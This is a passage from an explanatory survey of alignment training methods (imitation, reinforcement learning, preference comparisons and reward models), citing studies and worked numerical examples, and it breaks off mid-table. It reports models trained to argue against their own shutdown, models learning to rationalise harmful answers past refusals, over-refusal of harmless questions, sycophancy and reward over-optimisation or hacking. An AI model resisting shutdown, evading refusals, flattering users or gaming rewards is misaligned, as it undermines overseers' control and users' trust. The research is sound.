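de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea outside Anthropic with a deliberately trivial behaviour. They trained a small model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, and then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate stayed just as high when they excluded the boxed answer itself from the loss, so the stated policy was enough to carry the behaviour over.

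De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced the policy with a sentence unrelated to boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and they have no explanation. Without such a control, a comparison could therefore attribute to the reason an effect that comes partly from adding any sentence at all.

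They also trained models to express concern for animals or to argue against their own shutdown. More explicit reasons generally strengthened both behaviours. Reasons evidently help a learner to generalise whatever behaviour they accompany, so a developer who gives a bad reason will spread the wrong behaviour more effectively.

Refusals provide the cleanest separation of a phrase from its reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 answers to harmful requests and split each into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained models on different combinations, along with ordinary instructions, and tested them on harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to blow up a balloon. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

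| Training answers contain | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2–6% |
| Explanation that names the specific request | 80% | 4–5% |

Adding an explanation to the stock refusal made matters worse. Removing the refusal helped, though it made the model slightly less safe. Even opening every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to link it to superficial cues, such as the word "kill". That fits how the loss works, because the model can predict a phrase that opens every safety answer from a few alarming words, without working out what the user wants.

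The obvious remedy for the fever assistant is to state the missing rule in the answer: "I won't suggest a dose, because a falling temperature could make this look less serious than it is." The loss then rewards each token of the reason, as it does the rest of the answer. But the answer gets longer, and if every demonstration contains the same sentence, the learner may repeat it even to parents who ask about teething.

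### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, and many researchers expect it to generalise better than imitation for that reason. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), whose title became a slogan for this view, compared the two methods on a navigation task and a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning could handle rule changes introduced after training. The paper also found that models needed imitation training first, to stabilise the format of their output.

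Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and then looked for its cause. In their training data for the card game, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. At test time the prompt included a new rule that they counted as 5, but the models mostly kept using 10. When the researchers kept the new rule in the prompt but scored answers by the old one, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as it had in training, so it could still play and was ignoring the new rule. Because the card values never varied in the demonstrations, a model could match them either by reading the values from the prompt or by remembering them. Varying the values during training largely solved the problem, much as Skalse and colleagues' theory would suggest.

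Varied rules didn't help with harder puzzles, but worked solutions did, and the two together matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the worked solutions came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation did this well partly by copying behaviour that reinforcement learning had produced.

The length of training also matters, though the evidence conflicts. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar arithmetic problems peaks early in imitation training and then declines. Ren and colleagues trained models on long worked solutions to maths problems and found the reverse, with performance dipping and then recovering. After eight passes through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%, although the training data contained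 only maths. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the solutions. Safety also declined, because the models learned to justify giving harmful answers, for instance by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". The demonstrations had taught the models to persist in getting past obstacles, and they applied this to refusals too.

Reinforcement learning can only be as selective as its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The model beat its baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gain on the ten evaluations they checked. The study didn't train a model by imitation,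 so it can't show that demonstrations would have done worse.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) is a warning for anything like the fever assistant. Demonstrations of a safety procedure for repeat prescriptions raised a model's score on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195. They also made it question low-risk patients too much, and its overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318. Reinforcement learning then reduced the questioning and raised the overall score to 0.431, but that improvement hid a fall in the high-risk score to 0.032, well below the original 0.151.

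Imitation matters more in some finished systems than in others. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Gemini models to pretraining and imitation, and little to reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that simply deleting the bad examples often works surprisingly badly. Examples written by a model can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in them.

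### Skills that people can't describe

Demonstrations are most useful for tasks that people can do but can't explain. Robotics has many of these. Someone who can fold a shirt would struggle to list the forces and angles involved, and a reward for "folded" gives a robot little help if it has never come close to folding one. Imitating expert demonstrations is therefore a common way to train robots to handle objects, as *CAP* (2026) notes. Bedside manner may be similar, since the specifiers could write "calm but urgent" in a rubric but would probably find it easier to write the reply themselves.

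Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, offer some evidence that examples convey more than the obvious criteria. They trained a small model on 4,000 demonstrations for adult and child audiences, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 79.0% of decided cases. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 72.4% in the same comparison. A stronger language model wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment tests human know-how only indirectly.

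Plain imitation also left some of the information in the demonstrations unused. Wiliński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, which provided the worse examples that the demonstrations lacked. The classifier used eight features, such as helpfulness, topic and length. When they used its output as a reward for the model that had already imitated the demonstrations, the win rate rose to 85.8%.

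## Comparisons: what a choice between two answers reveals

Developers usually interpret comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the earlier formula for noisy comparisons with $k = 1$. If each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

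Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Each verdict pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite verdict. The force is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.06 when the winner leads by 2.7, the gap between the two fever answers.

### When everyone agrees

The force pushing the scores apart never reaches zero. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that standard training treats every winner as certain to win, while the formula gives certainty only when the difference in scores is infinite. Verdicts for the other answer pull the scores back together, but if annotators never choose it, the scores have no finite best value. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for finite scores, which is that chains of wins must connect the answers in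 both directions. If annotators apply a ban on doses perfectly, answers with doses never win, so the condition fails.

Something else then has to set the size of the gap, commonly a small penalty on large scores. Suppose every annotator rejects the paracetamol answer. If the penalty is 0.01 times half the sum of the squared scores, the fitted gap is 3.9, and if the multiplier is 0.001, the gap is 5.8. Neither number reflects how bad it is to give a dose. If every annotator also prefers correct spelling to a typo, that pair gets the same gap. So the ban is scored like any other strong preference, and enough smaller merits could outweigh it.

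### Which feature, and whether any pair tested it

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* also asks people about the features directly to find out which one decided a choice. More comparisons would help too, but only if the features vary separately. If every answer with a dose also delays the trip to the doctor, no number of comparisons can show which fault decided the choice. The specifiers could solve this by copying the good answer and adding a dose to the copy. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the dose, but it wouldn't show whether the ban covers other medicines or older children.

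Comparisons reveal nothing about a rule if no pair of answers differs on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer annotators prefer. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these answers differ more in content. The way developers generate the answers thus limits which preferences annotators can express.

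A verdict also doesn't show whether either answer was good enough. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) addresses this by giving annotators a "neither response is valid" option, and also asks them to grade the strength of their preference and briefly justify it in writing. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a forced choice looks the same whether the annotator found it clear, struggled with a serious conflict or thought it too trivial to matter.

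### Annotators who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model describes one person with one set of scores, but most datasets pool verdicts from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were applying.

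With unlimited verdicts on randomly chosen pairs, standard fitting provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the others. At the best fit, the total wins the model predicts for each answer match its actual total. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. This explanation ignores any penalty on large scores, but the theorem holds with one too.

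Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes consistently, the shares are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest fitted score, although most people rank A first. If we set A's score to 0, B gets about 0.3 and C about −1.2. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

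Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. C is nobody's favourite, but comparisons with it add more to B's total than to A's, so the result depends on which mediocre answers happened to be in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters pretended to rank B last, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win.

B might still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but we can't tell without knowing how much each group gains or loses, which the votes don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out gives 60% of users a gain of 1 each and the other 40% a loss of 10 each. The shorter answer wins the vote and gets a fitted score 0.4 higher, but it makes users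 worse off by 3.4 on average.

Noise can weaken this effect, because people with little at stake vote less consistently. If each user followed the Bradley–Terry formula with those gains and losses as score differences, the 60% would vote for the shorter answer only 73% of the time and the 40% almost never would. The shorter answer would lose with 44% of the vote. But with a 70–30 split, it would win with at least 51%, no matter how much the minority lost. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a 70–30 case to show that the harm from standard fitting can be arbitrarily large.

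This is consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons reveal almost everything about a reward function, because that theorem concerns one person's verdicts, whereas here each vote may come from someone new. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise verdicts can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons with hidden context can't always recover the order of the answers' average values. They also prove that standard fitting gets the order right if hidden context makes the answers' values vary independently and with the same distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the grant matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

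### How far the average can suffer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average welfare this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users vote by the Bradley–Terry formula with differences multiplied by $k$, the reliability from the earlier table. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

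$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

At $k=5$, a user choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best one 99.3% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a population whose votes split evenly between any two answers. For $k=5$, about 5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. The other users get 0 from the special answer and 0.02 from each of the rest. The special answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but nobody can tell from the votes which one it is.

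The standard method, a single reward model followed by reinforcement learning, can do much worse. When the policy must stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $k$, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in a vote. But *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to subgroups. All these bounds are for the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much users lose with a typical dataset.

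### Differences that annotators miss

Votes can also split when everyone wants the same thing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A misplaced decimal point in an infant's dose would be hidden. In Xing's model, the share $p$ of votes for the second answer satisfies

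$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d + a\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference a careful judge would see, $a$ is the attention this pair gets and $d$ is any pull from layout or habit. A vote near 50–50 could mean a small $\Delta$ or a small $a$, and the Bradley–Terry model always assumes the first. More votes of the same kind don't help, because they only pin down the sum on the right.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators choose A over B 55% of the time and A over C 55% of the time, because the differences are subtle, but they choose B over C 80% of the time, because C's layout is a mess. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 62.5%, so by the Borda result the fitted scores put B first. Xing constructs a case like this and also examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public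 site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The votes contain more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would explain, and no set of single scores can reproduce a circle. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, but so could differences in users' tastes.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose handling hidden context by giving each answer a distribution of scores. One version learns a mean and a variance for each answer, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, assuming each answer's score is drawn at random from its distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate should then get a wide distribution.

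They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model didn't know which criterion applied to which pair. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, and checked which it scored higher. These are the results for the version with fixed levels:

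| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness verdicts only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness verdicts only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. The answers explained 63% and 53% of the variation in scores for the separate halves, but only 41% for the combined data. Judging answers by the low end of their score distribution roughly halved the preference for harmful ones compared with the standard model. Judging them by the mean did worse than the standard model, so the benefit came from caution, and the developers chose how cautious to be. The test covered only the reward model's choices, not a chatbot trained on them.

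A distribution can reveal disagreement, but the votes don't show how much each side stands to gain or lose. In the Pell Grant case, the vote would still be 60–40 if the minority lost 1 instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving in to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another approach is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models each verdict as the result of evidence building up over time, and uses the timing to estimate average utility across different annotators. Xing found some support for this in an experiment on perceptual judgments, where response times gave information about the size of the gap that single verdicts did not. Timing may work less well for long answers about medicine, because annotators spend much of the time reading.

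### What preference datasets contain

To find out what annotators reward in practice, Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each pair's differences into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe the features in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Some of the effects were large:

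| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The two HH-RLHF figures show the problem with constraints in real data. Helping with a crime and sounding unsure counted equally against an answer, although the people who commissioned the data presumably didn't think them equally bad. The sustainability figure illustrates a misleading feature. About 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the penalty. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant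 to the prompts, but a reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

On Chatbot Arena, users often voted against answers that correctly refused toxic requests. A reward model trained on those votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the votes on 1,000 of the relevant pairs to match their own judgment of a good answer, which raised the score to 46.2% with no significant loss elsewhere.

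Human votes also correlate with answer length. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which answer in each Arena pair showed more of a given trait, and compared the marks with the human votes. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 complete agreement, structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Being more concise scored −0.09, which works against requirement 4 of the fever task. In another dataset, experts favoured longer answers less than non-experts did, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured them most. These correlations don't show that length itself won the votes, since a longer answer may also contain more of what the user wanted.

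Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and indirect language in the preferred answers, but no more willingness to accept the user's framing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the user deserved agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this effect came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on who compares the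 answers and what they think they are supposed to judge.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. After only pretraining and imitation, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy grew with the amount of comparison data, and that removing over 70% of one dataset did not affect it. Both findings can be true, because comparisons seem to add modestly to a tendency the model mostly has already, through many weak signals that are hard to filter out.

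### Why people still use comparisons

Findeis and colleagues note that it may be easier to say which of two answers is friendlier than to give each a friendliness score that stays consistent across a whole dataset. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when asking which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Someone who couldn't write a good poem can often recognise one, so comparisons aren't limited by a demonstrator's skill the way imitation is.

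Comparisons can also reveal standards that nobody wrote down. Movva and colleagues estimate, without having asked anyone about formatting, that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against the strong general trend. They also had the annotators' own explanations for 5,000 pairs. The explanation matched at least one of the features their method had picked out for that pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. Some of the mismatches must be errors in the method or vague explanations, but people also struggle to describe their own reasons accurately, and choosing between two answers doesn't require them to.

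People sometimes fail to apply a standard when choosing between answers, though, even if they can state it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) asked clinicians to pick the better of two medical answers and to score both against a rubric. It concludes that their choices are a poor proxy for clinical safety. When a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the study reversed the preference before ranking the models.

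## Reward models: what a fitted score adds and hides

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the policy tries, and asking people for each one would cost too much, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A reward model scores the answers instead, even kinds of answer that nobody compared.

### How a network extends the verdicts

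Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has finished pretraining, and often some post-training too. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scoring head, a small layer that outputs a single number. In its simplest form the score is

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the network has computed by the end of the answer, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts $w$, and usually the rest of the network as well, to fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

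Suppose annotators rejected a hundred answers that gave a dose of paracetamol. Training lowers the score of whatever those answers have in common in $h$. If the network represents a dose of ibuprofen in much the same way, the penalty also applies to ibuprofen. If the answers share a number followed by a unit, the penalty may also apply to an answer that mentions a temperature of 38°C. The annotators' verdicts are consistent with both generalisations. Which one results depends on how the network represents text, and it learned most of that before it was trained on comparisons.

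A single score also ranks answers when the specifiers have no preference between them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. It checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the gap is not larger, training might push a policy towards "green" over the other right colors about as hard as it pushes it away from "brown".

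### Scoring a million answers

The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score many answers with little human labour. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. A person spending a minute on each answer would need almost nine years of full-time work to score them.

Fitting also smooths out random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In one version, they added noise that changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The benefit of choosing high-scoring answers still grew with the amount of data in the same general way, though the curve fitted the results less closely. Similar answers share the network's parameters, so random errors in opposite directions tend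 to cancel. Errors that annotators share, such as a bias towards long answers, don't cancel, so the network learns them.

Developers can also reuse a fitted model to supply rewards, filter training data or pick the best of several answers to show a user. Many reward models are free to download. Some newer ones write out an evaluation before they decide. *RightDiff* (2026) trained two small models of this kind on about 109,000 comparisons and reports that they scored higher on average across two standard tests than any open reward model they were compared with, but they judge answers in pairs.

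### Values from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks trained on the same comparisons score new answers differently, as we would expect if the network determines how the model generalises from those comparisons.

One study tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored hundreds of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which was put in 54 phrasings, half of them about the worst thing. Psychologists had already sorted the answer words into agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

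Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, but both groups had more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring of all possible one-token answers. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

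The language models that the reward models were built on already showed this split. Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma did, both after pretraining alone and after instruction training. Christian and colleagues also used the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to calculate an implied reward, treating the change from one model to the other as if a reward had caused it. This implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

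To rule out differences in data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 comparisons did not close that gap.

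A large gap also remained in two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep the original next-token layer, and their training includes a penalty for getting worse at generating text. That may also preserve the base model's leanings, so the same number of comparisons might close the gap in an ordinary reward model.

One-word answers are an unusual test, and Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy on these scores, so we don't know how they would affect an actual assistant. But the test suits the question, because preference datasets probably contain few judgements on whether freedom is better than love. Where the comparisons provide little evidence, the score depends on the base model, yet it looks the same as a score based on thousands of judgements.

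Malik and colleagues found a related bias in ordinary answers. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models rank them. Because the answers differed in quality, the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of open models derived from Llama) each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. The bias was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A reward model that shares a base with the policy may therefore rank the policy's answers slightly higher than other reward models would.

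### How training finds the errors

A small error in a score can have a large effect on the trained policy. As shown earlier, training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reward model overrates one answer by $\varepsilon$ and scores the rest correctly, training inflates that answer's odds by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. An answer that should have appeared once in a thousand conversations then appears in about one in eight.

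Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the damage comes from errors that favour some answers over others, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. For instance, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the worst one only 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer narrowly comes out on top. If you drew pairs of different answers from the starting policy, the reward model would still rank 92% of them correctly. Applying the formula to these numbers gives:

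| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The score rises in every row of the table, but true quality rises at first and then collapses. This is over-optimisation, and it can't be detected from the score alone.

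Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured the pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained policies against imperfect copies of it. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point, then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for direct preference optimisation. The score can also improve steadily or decline immediately, depending on which answers the imperfect reward model scores too highly.

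The early work left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit: with $M$ comparisons and a permitted drift of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

Once the drift exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting errors. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. Their experiments covered that range, and the formula fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't run reinforcement learning, and they again used a larger reward model's score as the "true" quality.

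The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. This slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

### Errors among the best answers

The earlier calculation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that reward errors do the most damage among the highest-scoring answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, their formula implies that 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top-scoring tenth and under 1% from the bottom half. With a correct reward, the trained policy beats the starting model 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers that only to 89.8%, but reversing the better half lowers it to 60%.

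This is a problem for constraints, such as a rule against giving a dose. An answer that sends a baby to a doctor at once, explains why and then adds a dose is excellent apart from the one forbidden line. A reward model trained on few such answers may well score it near the top, and training on that score would then make the learner more likely to give the dose.

The starting model seldom writes excellent answers, so comparisons between them are hard to get. Developers can borrow answers from a stronger model, but a reward model may then learn superficial features of those answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained reward models on pairs of answers from the starting model, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. They also had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then look at two good answers and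 revise the rubric to tell them apart. In one case, two answers about a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20. The revision broke the tie by adding a line requiring urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned.

The table gives each trained policy's win rate against a stronger model, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on HealthBench, the physician-written test.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
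|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from many leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

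Adding Gemini's answers to the reward model's data improved the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which suggests that the reward model had learned something that makes GPT-4.1 choose an answer more often without improving its medical content. Zhang and colleagues note that others have successfully trained reward models on answers from other models, but with up to 20 million examples.

In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the most thoroughly revised rubrics delayed the decline. The revisions also helped the rubrics rank strong answers. After four revisions with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of strong answers and from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs of weak ones. (Ties counted as wrong, so these figures can fall below 50%.) But better ranking of strong answers can't fully explain the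 better policies, because drawing the four pairs from many models gave slightly lower agreement on strong answers, 47.9%, and yet trained a better policy. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's own preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

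Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. But accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning depends on. If a policy's likely answers score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the order may be perfect, but each score is so close to the average that the update hardly changes the policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when reward variance, the spread of scores across its likely answers, is low. The time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The theorem holds no matter how accurate the reward model is.

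The researchers used an existing reward model as the true standard. They made a copy that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers scores that were closer together, so its scores had lower variance. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they compared this copy with five fitted reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate copy improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a fitted reward model worked better than the true standard. Over longer training, the gains from fitted models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so accuracy still mattered. Variance and accuracy together predicted early improvement better than either did alone.

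The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so a reward model can suit one policy and be nearly useless for another. Malik and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on their nine tasks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Picking the best of 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
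|---|---|---|---|
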